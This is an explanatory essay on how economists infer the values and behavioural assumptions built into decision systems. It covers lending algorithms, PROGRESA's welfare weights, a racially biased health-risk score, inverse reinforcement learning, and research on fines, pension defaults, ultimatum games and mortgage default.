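Inconsistent examiners are unfair, but they give a rejected applicant some reason to try again. Suppose each of five loan officers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing a reliable borrower, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all five refuse is about 1 in 3,000. If all five instead rely on the same score, with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 5.

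Loan officers' mistakes were related too, since managers across America distrusted the same neighbourhoods and occupations. But a shared score can spread a mistake further. As *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) points out, landlords, insurers and employers use credit scores, as lenders do, so one error can make somebody lose out on both a flat and a job. The paper also finds that the scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, largely because their credit files contain less information.

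Uniformity does make mistakes easier to correct. A company can change one model in a day, whereas the British lender would have had to retrain 254 examiners, most of whom would soon leave. But this helps only if somebody notices the mistake. An applicant who never meets anyone has little chance to point it out, beyond what they can learn from any explanation the law requires the lender to give.

An applicant also loses the chance to tell someone what the file leaves out, such as that she missed two payments while in hospital. The value of an examiner's discretion depends on the examiner and on the score that would replace it. At the British lender, the examiners were better at avoiding early defaults than the credit score the company bought, probably because the score's makers designed it for the whole credit market rather than for people with poor credit.

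### Better at what?

Dobbie and colleagues compared the most lenient fifth of examiners with the next fifth, whose refusal rate was 8.5 percentage points higher. They then estimated what would have happened if a credit score or a machine-learning algorithm had chosen the extra applicants to refuse. For this comparison, they trained the algorithm separately for each outcome and did not let it use nationality, age or sex.

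| Who chooses the extra refusals | Change in early default rate | Change in long-run profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter examiners | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| Purchased credit score | −0.5 points | +£9 |
| Machine-learning algorithm | −3.9 points | +£33 |

The examiners are better than the purchased score at avoiding early defaults but worse on profit, so whether people or the score decide better depends on which outcome is chosen. The algorithm does best on both measures, but on profit it had the advantage of being trained on the outcome the company cared about, while the examiners were working for a bonus based on something else. Some of its lead on profit comes from this better objective and would disappear if the company trained it on early default instead.

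Dobbie and colleagues estimate that the lender would earn £55 more per applicant, or 21 percent, if an algorithm trained on long-run profit made all the decisions. They find no sign that its predictions were biased by nationality, age or sex. The estimate assumes that the algorithm correctly predicts the profit from people who never took a loan.

A comparison like this can rank two ways of making decisions by a chosen outcome, but it can't show that the outcome was the right one to pursue. Neither column of the table measures how the borrowers fared. Much of the long-run profit came from people who kept borrowing at around 600 percent interest, and the algorithm would correct the bias by lending to more immigrants and older people on those terms. About 45 percent of marginal borrowers defaulted on their first loan. Dobbie and colleagues say that the effects of such expensive credit on people's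 welfare are largely unknown, and they could not estimate them from their data. It is therefore unclear whether an examiner who refused an immigrant to protect a bonus denied that person a useful loan or prevented a ruinous one.

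## What do a system's decisions reveal that its design does not?

Dobbie and colleagues used the loans that the British examiners approved, and the profits that followed, to work out what the examiners were maximising. Similar reasoning can uncover welfare weights that nobody wrote down. Suppose a welfare office ranks two households equally for the same grant, although the first would gain 200 from it and the second 100. If the office is trying to do as much good as it can, it must value the two grants equally, so it gives each unit of gain to the first household half the weight of a unit to the second.

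Economists usually start with the weights and look for the policy that does best by them. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the weights come from a "social planner", who may be real or imaginary. To infer weights from decisions, one starts with the policy instead and asks which weights would make it the best choice. Economists have already done this with income tax schedules.

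### From approvals to weights

Kasy and Abebe give a version for yes-or-no decisions and call the results inverse welfare weights. If each approval costs *c*, a decision-maker who maximises weighted gains approves a person when that person's weight times their expected gain is more than *c*. An approval therefore shows that the weight is above *c* divided by the gain, and a refusal shows that it is below. Only borderline cases give an exact figure. Suppose a grant costs 100. A household that gets the grant but gains only 50 must have a weight above 2, and a household that is refused but would have gained 200 must have a weight below 0.5.

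The lender with a 10 percent cut-off refuses an applicant with a 12 percent risk of default, on whom it would expect to lose 20, although the applicant could expect to gain 56. So it must give applicants less than 20/56, or about 0.36, of the weight it gives itself. It also refuses an applicant with a 10.1 percent risk, on whom it would expect to lose about 1 while the applicant would gain about 79, which narrows the range to weights below about 0.01. Decisions near the cut-off thus reveal that the lender gives applicants effectively zero weight, although its code does not specify one.

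But they do so only for someone who knows what loans are worth to both the lender and the borrower. The other lender in the earlier example also refused everyone above 10 percent, yet it gave borrowers the same weight as itself. Its loans were worth less to borrowers, so at a 10 percent risk the borrower's expected loss of 20 cancelled out the lender's expected gain of 20.

Kasy and Abebe treat inverse weights as one measure of social power, because the system serves the interests of people with high weights. They therefore ask who chose the objective and who owns the data and the algorithm. They think the answers depend on history and politics, not on technical necessity. For example, a car buyer's repayment record helps the lender improve its scores, but the buyer has no say in what the lender uses those scores to maximise.

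### Who counted in PROGRESA

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that the Mexican government started in 1997. The programme paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, if they saw a doctor regularly or kept their children in school. Within poor villages, officials chose households by a poverty score. To create the score, they first classified households as poor or not by income per person, then built a formula that approximated this classification from characteristics such as occupation, housing materials and indigenous language. Villagers reviewed the lists of chosen households at meetings but changed few names.

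That formula did not include how much a household would gain. However, the government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000, so researchers could compare similar households with and without the money.

Björkegren and colleagues write the value of enrolling a household as

*w* × (*b*₁ × change in consumption + *b*₂ × change in sick days + *b*₃ × change in missed school days + *a*).

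Here *w* is the household's welfare weight, which can vary with its income, its size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head. Each *b* is the value of one outcome, and *a* is the value of giving a household the money regardless of the measured effects. Consumption enters as a logarithm, so a 10 percent rise counts the same for poor and richer households.

The first step was to estimate who benefited. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16 percent and reduced young children's sick days slightly, by 0.165 per child, but had little effect on missed school days. The effects varied widely between households, and indigenous households had especially large gains in consumption.

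The second step was to find the weights that best explained the ranking. The model assumes that a household with a higher value usually, but not always, ranks above one with a lower value. If two households had values of 2 and 1, the first would rank higher about 73 percent of the time. A computer searches for the *w*, *b* and *a* that make the actual order of 7,767 households most likely.

A high rank could mean that a household gains a lot or that its gains count for a lot. To separate these explanations, Björkegren and colleagues need characteristics that affect a household's gains but not its weight, so they use details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. That number helped to predict what the money would achieve, but it probably did not affect how much officials cared about a child in the household.

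The table gives the results on a logarithmic scale, so +0.10 means roughly 10 percent more and −0.727 means about half as much. The first two columns of figures describe the original score, the third describes a revised score from 2003, and the last comes from a survey of 429 Mexican residents in 2023.

| Characteristic | Priority in original ranking | Implied weight, original | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents' weight |
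|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.606 | −0.174 | +0.062 | +0.065 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each household member | +0.116 | +0.104 | +0.086 | +0.015 |
| Each year of head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Indigenous households ranked well above otherwise similar ones, but they gained so much more from the money that the ranking is consistent with a welfare weight about 17 percent lower than for other households. If all households had had the same weight, indigenous households' priority would have been +1.987 instead of +0.606. The other weights mostly follow the ranking, with poorer, larger and less educated households having both higher priority and higher welfare weights.

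The weights on outcomes are harder to interpret. About 55 percent of the estimated value came from simply providing the money and 45 percent from higher consumption. Less than 1 percent came from health and schooling, although policy documents had emphasised both. Officials may still have valued children's health. Families decided how to use the money, so each *b* measures only how far the policy's valuation of an outcome differs from the family's own, and the estimates for health and schooling are imprecise. Björkegren and colleagues do reject the idea that the policy simply deferred to families' choices.

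The paper describes the programme's welfare weights as similar to those of the residents surveyed. The two sets agree in direction on income, household size and education, but the residents' weights are much closer to equal. Residents also gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others, and they valued children's health more than the original policy did. Opinions may have changed in the two decades between the policy and the survey, so the survey is weak evidence of what Mexicans wanted in the 1990s.

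### Percentages or pesos

The finding about indigenous households depends partly on how the analyst measures a gain. Suppose the money raises one household's consumption from 100 to 120 pesos and another's from 200 to 230, and the two households rank equally. In logarithms, which measure proportional change, the first household gains more, so its implied weight is about 23 percent lower. In pesos, it gains 20 and the other gains 30, so its implied weight is 50 percent higher. The ranking doesn't show which measure is right. Logarithms are a common choice because an extra peso probably matters more to someone who has few, but choosing them involves a judgement about how to compare people's gains.

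The implied weight for indigenous households became positive when Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos, and also when they used only whether each household was eligible instead of the full ranking. In both cases it was still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. So there is good evidence that indigenous households were given high priority largely because they gained more, but weaker evidence that the programme gave them less weight than others.

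An auditor has to decide which outcomes matter to people, how to measure welfare or inequality, and whether to count only the people the algorithm handles or the whole population. These choices depend on the auditor's own values, so Kasy and Abebe tell auditors to make them openly before the audit starts.

The method also needs a good estimate of how much different people gain. PROGRESA had a large randomized experiment, but few lenders have assigned loans at random. Even PROGRESA's experiment missed some of the gains, because households shared some of the money with neighbours outside the programme. If some kinds of household shared more than others, enrolling them did more good than the estimates show.

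Analysts also have to decide which characteristics the weights can depend on. If officials favoured one race and the analyst left race out, the favouritism could look like a preference for the income level most common in that race. Finally, the data must contain enough variation. If every household had gained the same amount, analysts could not have separated the value of the outcomes from the weights on the people.

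### An audit of a health score

Some audits compare a system's decisions with its designers' stated purpose, without estimating any weights. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

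The researchers had the score's inputs, its target and the patients' later medical records. The inputs came from insurance claims and left out race. The target was each patient's total medical spending in the following year, which the developers used as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients in the study. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

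The reason was that Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people may still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Some Black patients distrust doctors, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. Even a model that predicted spending perfectly would have rated Black patients as needing less care than equally ill white patients.

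To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked as highest risk.

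| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these targets would be defensible, and each model was reasonably good at finding the patients the other two were trained to find. But changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

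Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked the sickest people within each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the target with an index of both health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

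Anyone who read the specification could have seen that the system predicted spending and did not use race as an input. A careful reader might also have suspected that spending understates the needs of people who have trouble getting care. But the size of the gap became clear only when somebody compared the scores with the illnesses and test results that doctors recorded the following year. The usual check, whether predicted costs match actual costs in each group, would not have revealed it.

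### Values, beliefs and mistakes

The audit implies a welfare weight if we assume that extra care helps people in proportion to their number of chronic conditions. A rule that treats a Black patient with 4.8 conditions and a white patient with 3.8 as equally deserving then gives the Black patient's gains about 79 percent of the weight it gives the white patient's. This assumption needs more support than the PROGRESA estimates do, because Obermeyer and colleagues measured how ill people were, not how much the programme would help them.

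Even if the figure is right, the makers of the score need not have valued Black patients less. They may have cared equally about everyone and wrongly believed that spending reflects illness equally well in both groups. Or they may have chosen spending as the target mainly to save money, which was part of the programme's purpose. The scores would be the same in both cases. The difference matters for blame and for the remedy, because better information would correct a mistaken belief but might not change anyone's priorities. It matters less for Kasy and Abebe's question about power, since the patients had no say in the target either way.

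PROGRESA's officials also had to rank households before the experiment's results were available. If they expected every household to gain equally, the weights they intended were closer to the priorities in the ranking. They would then have meant to favour indigenous households strongly, even though the ranking in effect counted those households' gains slightly less. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that a policy's implied weights can differ from its makers' preferences in this way. They suggest showing policymakers the implied weights so that they can change a policy that doesn't match what they want.

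### Why behaviour is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows the extent of this ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the rewards a person is pursuing from their behaviour. Engineers who infer preferences from clicks and ratings face a similar problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a *reward function*, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the planner could ignore her wants and produce exactly the behaviour observed. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer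 knows what she would do in every situation.

The lender that refuses everyone above a 10 percent risk may want profit and calculate correctly. It could also want to lose money and get every calculation backwards, or have no goal and follow a fixed rule.

Most people would use Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation, to dismiss the last two explanations as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner. By this measure, the backwards lender is about as simple as the sensible one, because its program only adds minus signs in front of the wants and the planner. The lender that wants nothing is among the simplest, since its program only has to list what the lender does.

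Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person would be longer. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why the same number affects her less when she buys wine. Their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language. But the problem of the minus signs is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

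Björkegren and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem. Their model can treat the cash as a benefit that goes first to favoured households, or as a burden that goes first to disfavoured ones. When they re-estimated the model with different random weights on the households, the estimated value of the cash could switch between positive and negative. They constrained it to be positive, which also fitted the original data better.

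To rule out absurd explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these. Revealed preference, for example, assumes that people's choices are rational. This often works well enough, but a borrower who misses a payment did not necessarily want to miss it. Inverse welfare weights similarly assume that the decision-maker is trying, with some errors, to produce the most weighted benefit.

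### Evidence that narrows the range

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate what else could help. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob's confident betting suggests he might have a better one. She stays in. If she wants to win money, she may have judged from the cards that she would probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she may have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. Her decision to stay in is therefore consistent with wanting to win and with wanting to lose.

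An observer could learn more by examining how Alice decides. If she works out her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above a half, she probably wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in when it is below a half, she probably wants him to win. This assumes the observer has correctly identified which part of her reasoning represents her chance of winning, which is easier with labelled computer code than with a human brain. The observer could also watch what she does when she already knows Bob's cards.

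People investigating institutions can look for the same kinds of evidence. A lender's spreadsheet of gains and losses can show why it chose a 10 percent cut-off, and the British examiners' bonus contract explained refusals that might otherwise have looked like prejudice. Decisions made after someone corrects a mistaken belief are especially informative. Once the health score's manufacturer confirmed the gap in illness, it began working on a different target, which fits the explanation that it had misjudged what spending measured. That explanation would have been much harder to believe if the manufacturer had seen the same figures and insisted on keeping total cost as the target.

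## What picture of human behaviour do economic systems build in, and is it accurate?

The behavioural assumption behind an economic rule is sometimes obvious. A city that fines illegal parking assumes that drivers will do it less if it costs more. An employer that offers an opt-in pension assumes that staff who would benefit will sign up. Evidence can count against these assumptions, as it could have against the car lender's belief that higher down payments would turn away the riskiest buyers.

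The assumption about behaviour is harder to spot in a school-choice system. In Boston, parents ranked schools, and until 2005 each school gave its places first to the children whose parents had ranked it first. Suppose a family slightly preferred school A to school B, and both were popular. If the family put A first and missed out, B might already be full of children who had ranked it first, so the family might do better to put B at the top. Officials who read the lists as a record of what parents wanted were assuming that parents would not work this out. Boston then adopted a method in which schools hold their places provisionally until the computer has gone through every child's list, so a family never loses a place by ranking honestly. But parents have to understand and believe this, because those who still rank tactically can end up with a worse school.

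### A fine for late parents

Fines are easier to test because the prediction is simple. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child collected late. The parents' contract did not mention a penalty. After counting late pick-ups for four weeks, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

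| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres and stayed high after the fine ended. One possible reason is that parents began to see the teacher's time as something they were paying for, and so stopped feeling guilty about being late. Suppose an extra half-hour is worth 12 shekels to a father who would feel 15 shekels' worth of guilt about keeping the teacher waiting. Without a fine, he comes on time. If a 10-shekel fine simply adds to the guilt, the total is 25 shekels and he still comes on time. But if the fine removes the guilt, only the 10 shekels remain, which is less than the half-hour is worth to him, so he comes late.

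Gneezy and Rustichini propose an explanation of this kind, based on social norms, but they also show that entirely selfish parents could have behaved the same way. Before the fine, parents did not know what a centre would do if they were often late, and it might have expelled their child. A 10-shekel fine showed them that the centre was lenient, and they still knew this after the fine ended. This explains the last four weeks more easily than guilt does, since guilt should return once the fine is gone. To explain those weeks with norms, Gneezy and Rustichini have to assume that once people have paid for something, they keep treating it as a commodity even when it is free. They conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The study is therefore evidence against a simple picture of fines, but not against the rational-agent model.

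The fine was also low compared with a babysitter's pay of 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, turned the experiment into a survey. People recruited online read about a similar situation and said how they expected to behave. Fines reduced their expected lateness, which returned to its starting level when the fines ended. Metcalf and colleagues also did not find the shift in moral concerns that the norm explanation predicts. As they acknowledge, a survey is not a field experiment, and people may expect a fine to deter them but then pay it on a busy afternoon. Still, the original experiment covered ten centres in one city, which is weak evidence for a general rule that fines backfire, even though more than 2,000 later works have cited it.

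### Acting "as if" rational

In a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player shoots as if he were solving the equations of motion, even if he has never seen them, so a theory that assumes he solves them will predict his shots well. Friedman applied the same reasoning to firms. Managers may follow habit, but firms that stray far from maximum profit tend to fail, so the surviving firms behave as if their managers had calculated how to maximise profit.

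This defence suits the car lender, whose score predicted repayment without explaining why people repaid. It is weaker when somebody wants to change the rules, as designers usually do, because two theories can predict equally well until conditions change. If the balls were heavier, for example, a player who relied on practice would play worse at first, while one who solved the equations could adjust at once.

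In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen attacked the standard economic picture of the person by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. If you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you ill, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and try to stop it even though doing so leaves you worse off, you act from commitment. The standard model can handle sympathy by letting one person's utility depend on another's welfare. It has more trouble with commitment, because the person knowingly chooses to be worse off.

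Sen objected to the claim that a person must have preferred whatever she chose, because it makes the theory true no matter what anybody does. He also criticised the theory for using a single ranking to represent what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks she ought to do. Somebody who had no use for these distinctions might be consistent, he wrote, but would be "a bit of a fool". His criticism also matters for prediction, because if people work hard or pay their debts partly out of commitment, designers who rely only on rewards and penalties will misjudge them.

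### Bargaining and saving

The assumption that people are selfish is easier to test than the assumption that they are rational, because it predicts particular choices. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another, who can accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. Yet students in rich countries typically offer 40 to 50 percent and often refuse very low offers.

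Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and colleagues tested whether this was true of people in general or only of students. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), they ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers, usually with at least a day's wages at stake. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The Machiguenga came closest to the selfish prediction, since they made low offers and hardly ever refused one. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused even offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift creates an obligation. No society fitted the selfish model fully. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating outside the family.

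Even a selfish proposer might make a high offer for fear of a refusal. Refusals are better evidence against pure selfishness because they cost the responder money. They are a problem for designs that assume selfishness, but not for the rational-agent model, which allows a consistent preference for fairness. The samples were small and the procedures varied between sites, but a 2010 follow-up with more uniform methods again found higher offers where people bought more of their food.

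Pension enrolment is one test of whether people choose what suits them. An employee who weighs up her options should reach the same decision whether she has to fill in a form to join or to leave, unless the form is a serious burden. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company that in April 1998 began enrolling new staff in its pension plan unless they opted out. Of those hired over the following year, 86 percent took part, compared with fewer than half of those hired the year before, although the plan's financial terms were the same.

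The default also affected how much people saved. Unless employees chose otherwise, the company put 3 percent of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, and about three in five of those automatically enrolled kept both the rate and the fund. Hardly anyone hired earlier had chosen that combination. Some of the new staff probably saved less than they would have under the old rule, because people who signed up for themselves often chose higher rates.

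Inertia may not be the only reason. Some employees may have taken the default as the company's advice, which is sensible for someone who knows little about investing. The effect on savings also shrinks over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined nine plans and estimated that, after accounting for people who changed jobs and withdrew their money, automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6 percent of income. New staff were more passive than the voluntary plan was designed for, but many did act later by withdrawing their money.

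### Three theories of mortgage default

Mortgages are a test with much higher stakes for the person choosing. During the Great Recession, about a quarter of American mortgage borrowers were *underwater*, meaning they owed more than their homes were worth. Suppose a woman owes $250,000 on a house now worth $200,000 and stops paying. Economists have three main theories of why.

- **Strategic default:** she can afford the payments but has decided that the house is a bad investment.
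- **Cash-flow default:** she has lost her job or suffered some other blow, and would have stopped paying even if the house had been worth $300,000.
- **Double-trigger default:** she would have kept paying if she had kept her job, and would also have avoided default if the house had been worth more than the debt, for instance by selling it.

Owners whose homes are worth more than their debts sometimes default, because selling takes time and banks are reluctant to lend to someone who has just lost their income. But economists generally assumed that such owners would sell. They therefore attributed nearly all defaults by owners who owed more than their homes were worth either to a strategic choice to stop paying or to a "double trigger", meaning negative equity combined with a shock such as job loss. Estimates of the strategic share ranged from 30 to 70 percent.

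The strategic borrower is most like the investor in an economics textbook, but all three theories can describe rational people. Someone with no income or savings who misses a payment may not have miscalculated. The theories disagree about whether most borrowers respond to the value of the house or to the money they have available.

### Linking mortgages to bank accounts

Lenders' files record missed payments but not lost jobs. Some earlier researchers used regional unemployment rates instead, which treat a man who has just lost his job much like his neighbour who still has one. This crude measure makes misfortune look less important than it is, and researchers may then attribute the unexplained defaults to borrowers choosing not to pay when they could.

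Ganong and Noel linked the records of 3.2 million mortgages to the borrowers' bank accounts at JPMorgan Chase. Because money paid into an account is an imperfect sign of trouble, they used 86,693 above-water defaulters as a comparison group. These borrowers owned homes worth more than their debts, so Ganong and Noel assume that a "negative life event", such as illness or unemployment, made them default. If life events also caused every underwater default, the incomes of underwater defaulters should have fallen by as much as those of the comparison group. Their incomes should have changed no more than those of underwater borrowers in general if life events played no part.

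Measured as a share of the monthly mortgage payment, income fell in the year before default by 92.8 percent among above-water defaulters and by 87.1 percent among the 52,519 underwater ones. Among all underwater borrowers, it fell by only 0.9 percent. The share of underwater defaults that required a life event is therefore

(87.1 − 0.9) / (92.8 − 0.9) = 94 percent,

which leaves 6 percent for strategy alone.

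To divide up the 94 percent, Ganong and Noel estimated how much being underwater itself raises the chance of default. House prices often fall where people are losing their jobs, so to separate the two effects, they used the fact that house prices in some cities consistently swing more than in others when regional prices change. They also controlled for local industries and employment. They found that being underwater raises the default rate by 43 percent, so 43 of every 143 defaults, or 30 percent, would not have happened if the borrowers had been above water. Subtracting the 6 percent that were strategic leaves 24 percent that needed both triggers.

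| Theory | What the default required | Earlier estimates | Ganong and Noel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Being underwater | 30–70% | 6% |
| Cash-flow | A life event | None | 70% |
| Double-trigger | Both | 30–70% | 24% |

### Who could have paid?

Kristopher Gerardi, Kyle Herkenhoff and colleagues had found far more strategic default in a 2018 study based on a national household survey. They counted borrowers as able to pay if their income covered the mortgage without a cut in their other spending. Ganong and Noel found that 39 percent of underwater defaulters in the same survey could pay by this definition, but so could 37 percent of above-water defaulters, who had no strategic reason to default. The definition therefore seems to reflect errors in reported income and spending more than strategy. The survey had only 244 defaulters, but in the bank records, too, about a third of each group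 appeared able to pay.

*What Triggers Mortgage Default?* (Low, 2022) uses a survey that asks about many kinds of trouble and is linked to the respondents' loan records. Nearly all defaulters reported at least one blow to their finances. In roughly a third of defaults, the trouble was something other than lost income, such as divorce, illness or an unexpected expense. A researcher who saw only those borrowers' incomes might well have classed their defaults as strategic. Low also finds that only 52 percent of homeowners who went through foreclosure were underwater, even after allowing for selling costs. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that owners with equity nearly always sell first. Respondents may prefer to report bad luck rather than a decision to walk away, and the defaults date from about 2014 to 2018, when the economy was recovering. Even so, the survey supports Ganong and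 Noel's low figure with quite different data.

It is easy to read too much into the 6 percent figure, because Ganong and Noel count as a life event anything that could make an above-water borrower default, including missing payments on purpose to qualify for easier terms. They cite an episode in which one company began offering generous terms to borrowers in default, and new defaults rose by 10 percent among the group studied. Those borrowers were weighing the terms on offer rather than the value of their houses. The study is strong evidence that few people default just because they are underwater, but not that few people respond to incentives.

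The split between cash-flow and double-trigger default is less certain. Ganong and Noel estimate that a life event alone was enough to cause 86 to 88 percent of underwater defaults among retirees, whose incomes depend less on the local economy. Their framework, combined with another study's results for people with an unusual kind of adjustable-rate mortgage, gives an estimate of 50 percent.

### Saving the calculating borrower

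John Campbell and João Cocco published a standard model of rational mortgage borrowers in 2015. Ganong and Noel find that it closely predicts how much income falls before default among people who owe up to 120 percent of their home's value. Above that level, the model's borrowers default with their incomes nearly intact and more than a year's income in savings. Real borrowers at that level had lost about five times as much income before defaulting, and defaulters who owed more than their homes were worth had on average less than two weeks' income in their accounts.

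Ganong and Noel can make the model fit the observed income losses by assuming that defaulting is as bad for borrowers as losing about $100,000. That figure could reflect a damaged credit record, attachment to the home, shame or moral conviction. In an earlier survey, 82 percent of respondents said that strategic default was morally wrong. Because Ganong and Noel chose the figure to produce the fit, the fit is not independent evidence that borrowers weigh up the consequences of default this way.

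In Friedman's view, the repaired model only needs to keep predicting well. Sen's distinction gives a reason to ask what the $100,000 consists of, since someone who keeps paying because she promised to may react differently to a change in the law than someone who fears losing her house. That fear does seem to affect some borrowers, as default rates rose when an Irish legal ruling removed the risk of repossession for certain borrowers.

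### Cutting the debt or cutting the payment

The theories imply different remedies. If people default because they owe more than their home is worth, lenders should forgive part of the debt. If they default because they have run out of cash, it is cheaper to lower the monthly payment and let them repay over more years. The US government faced this choice after 2009, when it set up the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) to subsidise easier terms for struggling homeowners.

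The programme used a formula to decide whether new terms were worthwhile for the investors who owned a loan. Holden, Scharlemann and colleagues (2011), in *The HAMP NPV Model*, who developed it, explain that it compared the payments investors could expect with and without the new terms. Put very simply, a loan passed if

fall in the chance of default × loss from a default > cost of the new terms after subsidies.

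If new terms cut the chance of default from 90 to 60 percent and a default costs the investors $100,000, the terms are worth up to $30,000 to them. *NPV Report*, an audit of the programme, found that about 5 percent of the 3.2 million homeowners turned down by March 2012, or about 160,000, had failed this test.

The main behavioural assumption was in the formula for predicting the chance of default, which used the borrower's credit score, missed payments, mortgage payment relative to income, debt relative to the value of the house, and the size of any payment cut. Both a lower payment and a smaller debt reduced the predicted risk. The FHFA, the federal housing finance regulator, likewise described debt relative to house value as a primary driver of repeat default. Holden and colleagues had little relevant data, because lenders had rarely offered large payment cuts before and the available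 loan records did not cover earlier periods when many similar borrowers owed more than their houses were worth.

Ganong and Noel (2018), in *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, used the formula's results to test the assumption. From 2010, lenders could forgive part of the debt as well as lower the payments, and the companies handling the loans ran the formula with and without forgiveness. Borrowers whose result was slightly better with forgiveness were 41 percentage points more likely to get it than those whose result was slightly worse. The two groups were otherwise similar, and their monthly payments fell by the same amount, so comparing them isolates the effect of owing about $30,000 less.

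Forgiveness changed the default rate by less than one percentage point over roughly three years. The Treasury's model had predicted a fall of 6.6 points, and Ganong and Noel can rule out a fall of more than five. The government spent about $10,000 extra on each of these loans. On the most favourable estimate, forgiveness prevented 1.8 foreclosures per 100 loans, so each foreclosure prevented cost at least $556,000.

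A second rule let them test payment cuts. HAMP accepted only borrowers whose housing payments took more than 31 percent of their income, and it lowered the payments to 31 percent. Someone paying 33 percent therefore got a cut of only about 6 percent. Borrowers just below the line were not eligible, but private schemes offered them larger cuts, mostly by spreading the loan over more years. The cuts were 18 percentage points larger just below the line than just above it, but the long-run value of the debt was about the same. The default rate was 32 percent just above the line and six points lower just below it. In the version they published in 2020, Ganong and Noel also find that cutting debt had no effect, whereas spreading out payments did.

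The experiments excluded many people who might have defaulted by choice, because applicants had to declare financial hardship and a lack of savings. Most who received forgiveness still owed slightly more than their homes were worth. Forgiving enough to bring their debt below the home's value might have prevented more foreclosures, because they could then have sold their homes. But Ganong and Noel calculate that, even if this had worked every time, it would have required forgiving about $2.5 million of debt for each foreclosure prevented from starting.

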